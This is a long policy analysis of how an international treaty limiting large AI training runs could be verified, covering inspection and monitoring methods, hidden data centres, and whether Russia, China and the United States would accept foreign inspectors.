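Inspectors can detect that training took place more easily than they can measure how much. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that power readings alone put only a loose limit on how much computation an operator could hide, but that the limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can also rerun the declared work.

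### How this differs from inspecting a missile

| | Missile under New START | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Reentry vehicles, which the treaty limited | Chips, although the treaty limits or requires reports on computation |
| Other uses of the site | Military | Business, research, intelligence and military work, sometimes on the same chips |
| What could leak | Weapon design and base layout | Models, training methods and customers' data |
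| When inspectors find a violation | While the extra warheads are still on the missile | Possibly after the model is finished |

Extra warheads had to stay on a missile to be useful in a war, so a later New START visit could still find them. A training run, by contrast, ends and leaves a file that the owner can copy and move elsewhere. Daley writes that discovering a run after somebody has copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Shavit would address this by checking chips continually and looking for runs that have reached only a fraction of the limit.

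A leak could also do more damage than one from a nuclear inspection. Anyone who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the model itself, whereas learning the shape of a warhead still leaves a spy with the work of building one. The draft treaty therefore bars inspectors from removing data or storage devices. Inspectors could still learn how quickly a country can bring computing power into use, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

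Military and civilian uses are also hard to separate. Daley places data centres between missile silos, which are easy to distinguish and observe, and biotechnology, which is much harder. Large data centres are easy to see, but inspectors can tell little about what they are computing by looking at them.

### Data centres that nobody declared

A perfect inspection of declared sites would miss training at a secret one. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can usually detect facilities with computing power equal to about 10,000 H100s. Such a site uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with a tenth of that computing power has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 H100s could fit in a 12-metre container.

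The figure of 10,000 comes from one study of satellite images and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But if somebody is trying to hide a facility, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They point out that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think many of the rest are traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

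Whether a hidden site matters depends on the treaty's limit. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above a specific number of operations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The table shows how long hidden chips running at their full rated speed would take to reach different limits. At half that speed, the times would double.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
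|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 3 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |

A site too small for satellites to identify would need years to exceed a limit of 10²⁷, but only days or months to exceed a limit of 10²⁴. Enforcing a strict limit therefore depends much more on informants and on tracking chips from the factory.

### Who would inspect, and how often

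Scher and colleagues would station inspectors in data centres full-time, at least at first. Before any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the operator would have to let officials review all the code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

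The draft also allows challenge inspections if an executive council approves them. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and any new action would require consensus. On their own, these rules would let either country block a challenge inspection of its own sites, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention does not let the accused country refuse. The draft acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

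*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, gives continuous monitoring priority over inspections. The proposal came out of an Uppsala University research event in April 2026. A new international organisation would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing. Its inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and other sites when the data looked unusual or a member asked. Suspicious data would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because governments may be reluctant to accuse a country that has a powerful ally.

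The Uppsala researchers base this design partly on 33 past treaties. In the cases they counted, countries inspected each other 95% of the time under two-party treaties, while international organisations supplied the inspectors nearly half the time under larger treaties. The organisations also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries did. The draft treaty combines both models by pairing an international technical body with separate American and Chinese checks. That seems sensible for two rivals who might not trust an international body to decide alone.

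Automatic triggers would need very reliable sensors. A power meter that took a reading every five minutes and gave a false alarm on 1% of readings would raise about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues reduce false alarms by combining a whole day's readings. Permanent inspectors could look into an alarm immediately, but they would see far more of the operator's work. They would also be hard to recruit. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

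The proposals also differ on whether limiting computation is enough. Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research as well, because they estimate that improved methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, including AI systems that review a company's code, auditors who work at the company full time, interviews with researchers, and search warrants approved by an international judge. Scher warns that some of the 28 may prove undesirable.

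These methods would be harder to apply than a chip count. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new techniques in two leading models came from work that used less computing power than eight H100s provide. That is far too little for a satellite to detect. Inspectors would also have to judge whether an idea was forbidden, which New START did not require of inspectors counting reentry vehicles.

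### Which methods are ready

| Method | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Visits and serial-number checks | Usable now | Show where chips are, but not what they did |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Need little preparation | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Satellite searches | Work for large sites | Miss small or well-hidden sites |
| Location checks using signal delays | Basic prototype on Nvidia's H100 | Cover only chips that are installed and connected |
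| Power meters | Tested on single chips and in simulations | Need trials at real data centres |
| Recording network traffic | Design stage | Needs equipment that both sides trust |
| Operation counters built into chips | Need 18 months to four years of development, then about four years to spread | No working prototypes |

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) rates periodic inspections and continuous monitoring of data centres as highly ready, and location tracking built into chips as least ready. Avellar and Grunewald, writing a year later, think location checks could be in use within about a year. A server at a known place would send a chip a message and time the reply. Because the reply cannot travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Nvidia is developing a version of this check, which probably explains much of the difference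 between the two assessments.

The high rating for continuous monitoring looks too generous if the operator is a government determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues think such operators could probably get around monitoring devices inside and outside the chips until researchers make substantial progress. Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 hardware methods in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that those most useful for a treaty, such as operation counters and cryptographic proof of training, were the least developed.

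*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that more physical access can often substitute for missing technology. A treaty signed soon would therefore need more intrusive inspections than one signed after the technology matures.

### Could better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that better technology may not solve this problem. Software that can find an undeclared training run in chip records can also extract other information from them, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing supply is. A government that fears this will hand over less data. That leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which increases the government's original fear.

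Governments can also store the data, so the inspected country has to consider what more capable AI systems might learn from it later. Better analysis reduces the access that inspectors need, but it may also reduce the access that the inspected country will allow. If the access it will allow falls faster than the access inspectors need, an agreement becomes harder to reach. Daley does not measure either effect, so the argument shows only that better monitoring could have this result.

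The main reply to fears about secrecy is that inspectors don't need to see most of the data. A monitoring system could report only whether the chips had carried out an undeclared run, and the host could check what the system had collected, kept and disclosed. Daley calls this "filterability" and recommends it. The missile sensor at Votkinsk was a simpler version of the idea. Cryptographic methods might go further by proving that a report was correct without revealing the records behind it. Baker thinks secure methods for inspecting chips could reduce fears about secrecy to a level governments accepted in nuclear arms control.

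Researchers have used these methods to reduce the information that leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley notes that this does not show they would work against a hostile government. Even a series of yes-or-no reports could reveal a pattern, especially when combined with satellite images, hiring records and research papers. A rival can study those other sources without inspections, so the host only has to decide whether the inspection reports would add too much to them.

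Cryptography also cannot determine how much doubt a government should accept, which Kennedy and Khrushchev disagreed about. Daley suggests that the two countries' experts test monitoring systems before their governments commit to negotiating positions. An international group of scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but its work took two decades. Daley wants much shorter rounds of testing for AI, perhaps beginning with separate national exercises. He also wants rules that both countries can revise as the technology changes.

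## Whether Russia would accept inspection of its AI facilities

Russia has a very small share of the world's AI computing power. Customs records suggest that 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Russia shares the remaining 18% with Europe, Japan, India, the Gulf states and every other country.

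The best-known Russian AI machines belong to Yandex, which runs the country's main search engine. In 2021 Yandex built three supercomputers, Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov, with about 3,800 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Together they have roughly the computing power of 1,200 H100s. The world total in May 2026 was around 20 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so the three machines account for about 0.006% of it. Russia certainly has other AI chips, some of them undisclosed, but it would need about 170 times the computing power of these three machines to reach 1% of the world total.

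Russia makes no advanced AI chips, and American sanctions have halted its imports of them, according to *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne. Tom's Hardware reports that Sber, the state-controlled bank that develops the GigaChat models, relies on stockpiled Western chips, Chinese alternatives and Russian products that can't yet support leading AI work. Sber's chief executive, German Gref, went to China in May 2026 to discuss buying the best Chinese chips, but the talks were inconclusive.

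Some foreign chips may still be reaching Russia. Russian customers used about six times as much AI chip capacity in the cloud in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, according to IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race*. Cloud companies could have met part of the increase by using chips they already had more heavily, but probably not all of it.

In September 2026 Gref said that a shortage of computing power had left Russian models about half a year behind China's, Computerra reported. Russian companies can build on models that Chinese developers have released, which makes his estimate less optimistic than it sounds for a country with so few chips. On Yandex's platform for business customers, Yandex's own models handled only 54% of the text processed in the first half of 2026. Qwen and DeepSeek, two Chinese families of models, handled almost 35%, according to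 Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026).

A more favourable comparison, in the Gaidar Institute's *Kirill Chernovol* (2026), puts Russia level with Singapore and Japan in the number of cloud clusters with AI chips that each country's companies run, but it does not account for the clusters' size.

Military use is harder to measure because some of it needs no data centre. In June 2025, for example, Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that carried a small Nvidia computer to help it find targets by itself. Inspectors who counted chips in data centres would miss such drones. The models that guide them are probably small enough to train on far fewer chips than a treaty would cover.

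### Would an agreement need Russia?

The answer depends mostly on where the agreement sets its limit on training compute. Running together at full speed, Yandex's three supercomputers would take about 26 years to perform 10²⁷ operations, the highest limit in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. They would reach 10²⁴, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, in about ten days. A strict agreement would therefore need Russia as a party, while a looser one would mainly need Russia not to host anyone else's banned training.

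Hosting on that scale would be difficult but possible. To perform 10²⁷ operations in a year, a foreign company would have to bring in about 32,000 H100s or their equivalent and run them at full speed. Governments that tracked chips from the factory would have a fair chance of noticing that so many were missing, but they would have more trouble finding the building where the chips were running.

Russia is planning new data centres that satellites may struggle to identify. Putin has ordered his government to draw up plans by the end of 2026 for sites in Kemerovo and Yakutia, two coal regions far from Ukraine. *Russia Maps Out New Data Center Plans* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, wants to put data centres underground, possibly in old coal mines. Kemerovo's governor likes the idea partly because mines could provide natural cooling.

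Russia has an obvious reason to put AI chips in mines, because Ukrainian drones have been hitting its data centres. But a mine would also hide the chips from satellites, and analysts could not easily tell whether it was being used for protection or for secret training.

Russian companies may also do more of their computing abroad. A new decree lets them use foreign data centres if the security services agree. In October 2026 the Kazakh bank Freedom Holding said it was ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's latest B300 chips. At the usual eight chips per server, the full order would have four or five times the computing power of Yandex's three supercomputers. Freedom Holding has not said that it will rent the servers to Russian customers, and its founder has cut his business ties with Russia. But if Russian companies did rent large clusters in Kazakhstan, inspectors would need Kazakhstan's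 permission, not Russia's, to check that work.

### What Russia has said about AI rules

Russian policy treats AI as a matter of national independence. The country's first federal AI law took effect on 1 September 2026 and made "sovereign AI" a national goal. Putin wants Russia to develop its own infrastructure and standards, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

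The state is also tightening its control over private data centres. Putin has ordered their owners to reserve 10% of their space and capacity for Russian information resources and to hand it over within a day if necessary, according to РБК's *Путин обязал частные дата-центры резервировать 10% мощностей*. This could complicate an inspection, because an operator could tell inspectors that certain racks were off limits for government work, and they would have no simple way to check.

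At the United Nations, Russia has resisted new rules on military AI. In December 2024, Russia and North Korea cast the only votes against a General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain. The nonbinding resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In separate talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, Russian delegates have argued that existing law is enough and that each state should decide how to keep its weapons under human control.

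Russia has been more relaxed about civilian AI. In March 2024 it let the UN General Assembly adopt an American resolution on safe AI without a vote, but the resolution excluded military uses and provided for no checks.

None of these positions addresses foreign inspectors at data centres. They suggest that Russia would object to a new body with power over military computing, but not how it would treat checks on commercial sites. The rest of this section is inferred from how Russia has treated other inspectors.

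### How the old disputes would apply to data centres

Russia complained repeatedly that other countries could see more of its territory than it could see of theirs. With AI, equal numbers of visits would strongly favour Russia. With ten visits a year, it would see some of the most advanced data centres in the world. Yandex has six large data centres, according to DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026), an analysis by researchers at Aalto University, so foreign inspectors could see them all using six of their ten visits.

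The United States would have little reason to offer such a trade. Russia might ask for chips instead, or for an end to the sanctions that keep them out. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and get access to civilian nuclear technology. But Russia could use the chips in its war in Ukraine, so the United States is unlikely to agree before the war ends.

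The war also gives Russia a better reason to refuse inspectors at data centres than it had at missile bases. Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit Yandex data centres in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir. Ukraine described the strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on its own data centres and telecommunications sites. The damaged centres and a site used by Sber together had about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity. The centres in Sasovo and Vladimir housed all three of Yandex's supercomputers.

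Outsiders still don't know what happened to those machines. Four computing specialists thought the machines were seriously damaged, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). The data centres draw in outside air for cooling, so soot could have reached the electronics and caused short circuits even if the flames did not. According to the Russian technology site CNews, Yandex says the machines are unharmed and that it is moving them to new sites.

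An inspector could probably find out in a day whether the chips still worked by switching on a sample of them. The result would be very useful to Ukraine, because it would show whether the strikes had worked and help it decide whether to try again. The inspector's inventory and map of the racks would also be valuable, because they would show where Yandex had moved the machines.

When Putin objected to inspectors at nuclear bases in 2023, Podvig could reply that both countries had known those sites well for decades. That reply would not apply to a supercomputer that had just been moved to a secret location. Even an agreement without visits would require Russia to declare where its large clusters are, and an enemy could use that declaration to choose targets in wartime.

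If Ukraine agreed to leave inspected sites alone, international staff living at a Russian data centre could also help protect it from attack, as the experts at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant may have done there. Ukraine would presumably want Russia to stop hitting Ukrainian data centres in return. But Ukraine would face less foreign pressure to spare a data centre than a nuclear plant, because a strike on a data centre mostly harms its owner and customers, while a strike on a nuclear plant could spread radiation across several countries.

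The travel problems Russia raised in 2022 would be easier to solve. An international body could recruit inspectors from countries with direct flights to Moscow, or keep staff in Russia for months at a time. Operators could also send selected chips to a neutral site, as Shavit suggests.

Sanctions would create a problem that New START never had. The serial numbers that inspectors read can also help investigators trace a chip to its original buyer. If some chips reached Russia in breach of sanctions, an accurate inventory would help the United States identify the smugglers and cut off the supply. Russian operators would therefore have a reason to lie about their chips even if they had done no forbidden training.

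The United States could reduce that risk by promising in the agreement not to use the inventory to enforce sanctions, but Russia did not trust similar promises about Open Skies photographs. Alternatively, the agreement could replace each serial number with a code that only the inspectors could match to a chip. This would be safer for Russia than a promise, but the inspectors would still have to keep the original numbers from their own governments.

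Russia would probably also link AI inspections to other disputes, as it linked New START to the war in Ukraine. Such linkage helped end the nuclear inspections, but an AI agreement may be impossible without it. Limits on AI training offer Russia little by themselves, so other governments would have to add something it wants, such as sanctions relief.

Such benefits would also give Russia more to lose by leaving. An AI agreement could restrict chip sales to countries outside it, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in chemicals. That threat is weak now because Russia already cannot legally buy the best American chips. It would be much stronger if China joined the restrictions, or if Russia first regained access to chips that it could then lose.

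### Do closed missile bases mean closed data centres?

Russia stopped inspections of its missile bases after hosting them for decades, but this does not mean it would certainly refuse to open its data centres. That conclusion assumes that Russia's willingness depends mainly on how sensitive a site is and that data centres are at least as sensitive as missile bases, when many are less sensitive. A commercial data centre that runs taxi apps and chatbots has more in common with a chemical plant, and Russia still belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international staff inspect chemical plants.

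Secrecy may also matter less for Russian AI than for American AI. More than 40% of the text processed on Yandex's business platform passes through foreign models that Yandex's competitors can get elsewhere, so a spy would gain nothing by stealing a copy of one. Customers' data and Yandex's own models would still need protection, but an inspector could find fewer valuable secrets than at a leading American laboratory.

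However, the sensitivity of Russia's missile bases does not fully explain why it closed them to inspectors. If Podvig is right that Russia's leaders did not want to deal with Washington, they could refuse to let American inspectors into even a harmless data centre for the same reason. The pessimist's conclusion may therefore be right about American inspectors, even though the comparison between missiles and chips is poor. It is less convincing for inspectors from an international body.

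Moscow accepted American inspectors from 1988 to 2020, through several crises, and international bodies still have some access to Russian sites. This shows that no Russian principle rules out foreign inspectors and that Russian companies and soldiers can learn the procedures, which could be useful if the government changed its mind about inspections.

But nuclear inspections gave Russia benefits that AI inspections would not. Russia and the United States had similar numbers of nuclear weapons and could destroy each other, and inspections let Russian officers check the forces that threatened their country. The treaties also confirmed Russia's standing as the equal of the United States. In AI, Russia is far behind the United States, and Putin's spokesman, Peskov, acknowledged in July 2026 that Russia "cannot compete with the leading American language models".

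The access that international bodies still have is also weaker evidence than it looks. Their work mostly concerns civilian material, old weapons or data that Russian staff collect themselves. Russia stopped Vienna Document visits even by neutral countries when it was preparing to invade Ukraine, so it might have refused to let an international team into a data centre then too.

Russia's weakness in AI gives it some reason to support an agreement. A limit on the largest training runs would hold back American and Chinese companies, while Russian companies, which are far below the limit, could carry on and narrow the gap. But Russia would get most of that benefit whether or not it signed. It could praise the limit, stay outside the agreement and admit no inspectors. The other parties would then have to decide whether Russian participation was worth offering concessions for, and if the limit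 were 10²⁷ operations, they might reasonably decide that it was not.

Inspections could also embarrass Russia by showing how little computing power it has, but this is probably a minor obstacle because Russian officials already complain openly about the shortage. Britain resisted inspection between the world wars partly to avoid a similar embarrassment. Peskov said in the same speech that Russia was among the five countries in the AI race. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, disagrees and blames Russia's position on weak property rights and the lack of independent courts as well as the war and sanctions. A count of Russia's chips would help settle the disagreement.

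### Which kinds of checks Russia might accept

The table rates four possible arrangements. Russia has not stated a position on any of them, so the ratings are inferences from its past conduct and present circumstances.

| Arrangement | What Russia would have to accept | During the war in Ukraine | After a settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors from rival governments | American officials inside data centres | Very unlikely | Unlikely unless Russia gets chips or sanctions relief |
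| International inspectorate | Staff of an international body, with limits on what they see | Unlikely | Possible at commercial sites |
| Remote monitoring | Regular data from meters, chips or network devices | Unlikely | Possible, especially if Russian staff run the equipment |
| Limits without verification | A public promise | Likely if the United States and China make the same promise | Likely |

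American inspectors would face nearly every obstacle at once. Russia would have to deal directly with the United States, trust it not to pass information to Ukraine, and let it see chips that Russia may have obtained in violation of American sanctions. A settlement in Ukraine would remove only some of these problems. The Soviet Union took more than thirty years to accept American inspectors at its missile sites, and it did so under a leader who wanted better relations.

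Russia would be more likely to accept an international inspectorate, particularly one that copied the parts of the chemical weapons system Russia still supports. Inspectors would check declarations at commercial sites, use managed access to protect customers' data, and take little away from the sites. Russia would probably oppose giving the inspectorate power to name violators, since it rejects the OPCW's power to do so. It might also demand a say over where inspectors came from. Military data centres would almost certainly stay outside such a system, so inspectors could not rule out a secret military training run.

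Remote monitoring would not require visas or foreign visitors, but it would still reveal sensitive information. A power meter that detects training would also show whether a bombed data centre was working again. A location check would show roughly where a chip was, which Yandex would want to hide while moving its supercomputers. These objections would be much weaker once the strikes stopped.

Russia's nuclear test-ban monitoring stations, which its own staff run, are the best precedent for remote monitoring. But several stopped sending data after the 2019 explosion on the White Sea, when foreign experts most wanted it. An AI agreement would need to treat a loss of data from a facility's meter as grounds for a visit by inspectors, and Russia might reject that condition even if it accepted the meter.

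Satellites could monitor Russia without its consent, but less effectively than they monitor countries with larger AI industries. Russia's grid operator puts the total power capacity of the country's data centres at 4.2 gigawatts, and DIESL notes that much of this goes to cryptocurrency mining. Mining sites, like AI clusters, use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat, so analysts looking for hidden clusters would have many false leads to rule out.

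Russia would most easily accept limits without verification, as Putin's offer to keep New START's limits for a year suggests. Russia cannot exceed a limit of 10²⁷ operations, so other countries could accept its promise to stay below that limit without much risk as long as it remained short of chips. A promise to stay below 10²⁴ would give them little assurance, because a cluster the size of Yandex's three supercomputers could exceed that limit in under two weeks without leaving any sign recognisable in satellite images.

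The most realistic way to get inspectors into Russian data centres to verify a strict limit may be through whoever sells Russia its chips. If China began to supply chips in large numbers, it could insist on visits to confirm where they were, as the United States does with some of its own exports. Russia would probably accept Chinese engineers more readily than American officials, and it could not easily find another supplier. But China may not have many chips to sell. Epoch AI expects Huawei, which makes the chips Sber wants, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The United States would also have to trust China's reports about the data centres of a close partner.

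## What China and the United States may conclude

A limit on AI training would achieve little without the United States and China, though a loose one might work without Russia. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power. China has much less, but still has roughly two million H100 equivalents if Epoch AI's estimates are right. A tenth of that capacity, running together at full speed, could perform 10²⁷ operations in about two months.

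Neither government appears to have said publicly whether it would admit foreign inspectors to its AI data centres. The best evidence is how each has treated other inspections and what each has said about AI rules and AI chips.

### China's refusal of nuclear limits

China has never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear weapons or let foreign inspectors count them. Its officials say the United States and Russia, which own about nine-tenths of the world's warheads, should make deep cuts first. SIPRI put China's arsenal at about 600 warheads in January 2025, when the United States and Russia each had more than 5,000. Chinese officials also say that China keeps only the minimum it needs and has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. They consider that promise more important than a published count.

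A country with a small arsenal has a better reason for secrecy than a country with a large one. If the United States knew where every Chinese missile was, it might hope to destroy most of them in a surprise attack, while China could not hope to do the same. This argument for secrecy weakens as China's arsenal grows and satellites improve. In 2021 American researchers found about 300 new missile silos in commercial satellite images, so China had already lost some of the secrecy it was defending.

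Like Russia, China has tied nuclear talks to other disputes. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held only one round, in November 2023.

China is behind the United States in computing power as well as warheads, so it might refuse to declare its data centres until it has caught up. But a three-way nuclear treaty could fix China in third place, whereas a limit on the largest training runs would mostly hold back American companies. That may be why China avoids nuclear talks but calls for AI rules.

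Declaring its data centres would still harm China's interests because, as in Russia's case, an accurate inventory would reveal smuggled chips and possible targets for attack. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller includes hiding facilities among the ways a country might protect its AI projects. A country would find this hard to do if it had also declared them.

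### Chemical inspectors in China

China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has since hosted hundreds of OPCW inspections, many of them at commercial plants. It also declared former weapons production sites for the inspectors to check. Japan pays for the destruction of chemical weapons its troops left in China in 1945, and OPCW staff monitor the work. China has an obvious interest in that work, so the factory inspections are better evidence of its willingness to be inspected. There it accepts the same burden as other members and gets little from each visit.

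Despite these inspections, the State Department says it cannot certify that China is meeting its obligations, citing Chinese research on toxins and drug-based agents. Routine visits to declared plants are poorly suited to finding such research, much as visits to declared data centres would miss a hidden training run.

China would probably find it harder to open a data centre to inspectors than a chemical plant. The tools that limit what inspectors learn are less mature for AI than for chemicals. Chinese law also restricts sending important data abroad, so the government would have to make an exception for any records inspectors took away.

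### Chinese proposals for AI rules

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a global action plan on AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. In October 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi said China and the United States should keep AI under human control and discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He did not mention inspections or any other way to check compliance.

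Some American analysts think the proposals are insincere. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) describe the new organisation as a way for Beijing to set the rules and speed up the flow of technology to itself and its allies. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. Their suspicion is reasonable, since a country that is behind gains from both. But a country that wants a rule for selfish reasons can still follow it if others can check its compliance.

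China would probably prefer an international inspectorate to American inspectors, especially one it had helped design. But the more influence China had over such a body, the less likely the United States would be to admit its staff.

### The dispute over tracking chips

China's closest experience of foreign monitoring of AI hardware is a dispute over chips made by the American company Nvidia. In May 2025 the US senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported advanced chips to catch smuggling. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had made less powerful to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking. It also said American experts had stated that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was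 mature.

Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches, and the regulator published no evidence that they did. But two weeks later, journalists reported that American officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers, though not in the chips themselves. The report made China's suspicion look less far-fetched. Chinese officials also urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work.

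China was probably motivated by more than security, because it also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it could buy under licence, as it tried to build up its own industry (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

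The dispute is an imperfect test of how China would treat monitoring under a treaty. The location checks would have let the United States learn where chips were in China without giving China any information in return. They were meant to keep China from getting chips, so China had no reason to want the checks to work. A treaty could offer China the same information about American chips, or access to better chips.

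A treaty would not remove the other Chinese worry, that a rival's hardware might do more than its maker admitted. New START's inspectors dealt with a simpler version of this problem by testing the host's satellite receiver at known locations and sealing it in a case. A chip with billions of transistors is harder to check. Simple devices outside the chip, such as power meters, would be easier to trust. The two countries could build a batch of these devices together, and each could take apart a random sample before they installed the rest.

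The United States would want similar reassurance. It has barred new telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE since 2022 because it fears spying, so it would be very unlikely to let a sealed Chinese device record the traffic of an American AI laboratory.

### American treaty exits

China also has reason to ask how long an American promise would last. The United States has left four major security agreements since 2002.

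| Agreement | Year of exit | Main American reason | Had the other side broken it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 2002 | Wanted defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea | The United States did not rely on a violation |
| 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | 2018 | Thought the terms too weak and too temporary | IAEA reports had repeatedly found Iran within the main limits |
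| INF Treaty | 2019 | Russia had deployed a banned missile | Yes, and NATO agreed |
| Open Skies Treaty | 2020 | Russia was restricting flights | Yes, but most allies wanted to stay |

American officials say that a treaty with a country that cheats binds only the United States. Dodge and Hochberg make the same argument, and add that American institutions rule out cheating in return. The INF Treaty is their strongest example. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and spent more than four years trying to change its behaviour before leaving. Under New START, Russia was also the first to refuse inspections after the agreed pause lapsed.

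Russian violations explain only half of the cases in the table. Of the others, the Iran deal is probably the most worrying for China. Iran accepted some of the most demanding inspections ever negotiated in return for sanctions relief, and the United States restored the sanctions anyway. In June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites that IAEA inspectors had visited for years. The bombing does not show that inspectors helped to choose the targets, because Western intelligence agencies already knew the sites well. But a Chinese official could fairly conclude that accepting inspectors had protected neither the sites nor the sanctions relief.

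If China opened its data centres in exchange for advanced chips, the United States could stop the deliveries after the next election, but China could not take back what the inspectors had learned. China would therefore want benefits that are hard to reverse, such as equipment to make its own chips, while the United States would want to offer benefits it could withdraw if China cheated. Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, points out that rewards work best when they are continuous and conditional on good behaviour. That suits the American position, but such an arrangement helps China only if China can also withhold something of comparable value.

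American officials may see Russia's conduct as a warning that China could stop complying with verification under an AI agreement and still benefit from American restraint. Russia ended inspections and stopped sending data, yet the United States kept limiting its warhead numbers for almost three years. China would need less time than that to benefit.

### American objections to AI oversight

The Trump administration has opposed international control of AI since it took office. In February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also rejected any "globalist scheme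 of control". The United States has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

Kratsios objected to global institutions, which leaves some room for a two-country arrangement like New START. Bessent has been willing to talk to China, but in May 2026 he said he did not think there would be discussions if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted to establish American best practices and values and then "roll those out to the world". Letting Chinese inspectors into an American data centre goes much further than that. The United States also has more to lose from such visits than China does, because the most advanced models and most of the chips are American.

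Dodge and Hochberg make a fuller case against an agreement. They think China wants AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat. In their view, American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They also think China wants to slow everyone else down while it catches up.

They add that AI cannot be counted and capped like missiles. The same model can write a legal brief or help with a cyberattack without any change in a country's inventory. The resources that matter are hours of chip time, model weights, engineers and electricity, none of which they consider suitable for inspections or ceilings.

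The example of the legal brief is a good argument against regulating every use of a model through inspections. It is less persuasive against a limit on training, because inspectors can count chips and estimate how much computation those chips could do. The proposed methods have serious gaps, but the gaps do not make chip time impossible to measure.

Their argument about cheating is a reason to insist on verification, and it would rule out a treaty only if verification could not work. The Soviet and Russian record is also more mixed than they suggest. The State Department still certified Russian compliance with New START in early 2022, and inspectors had confirmed the destruction of the Soviet Union's intermediate-range missiles.

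Dodge and Hochberg would instead have the United States and its allies deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise. They cite estimates that the West's advantage in these inputs could last five to ten years. Denial has the great advantage of not requiring China's agreement. But the United States would still have to find out where its chips went, and Dodge and Hochberg describe current enforcement as leaky. They mention a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities had sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. Better chip tracking would therefore help with denial as well as with a treaty.

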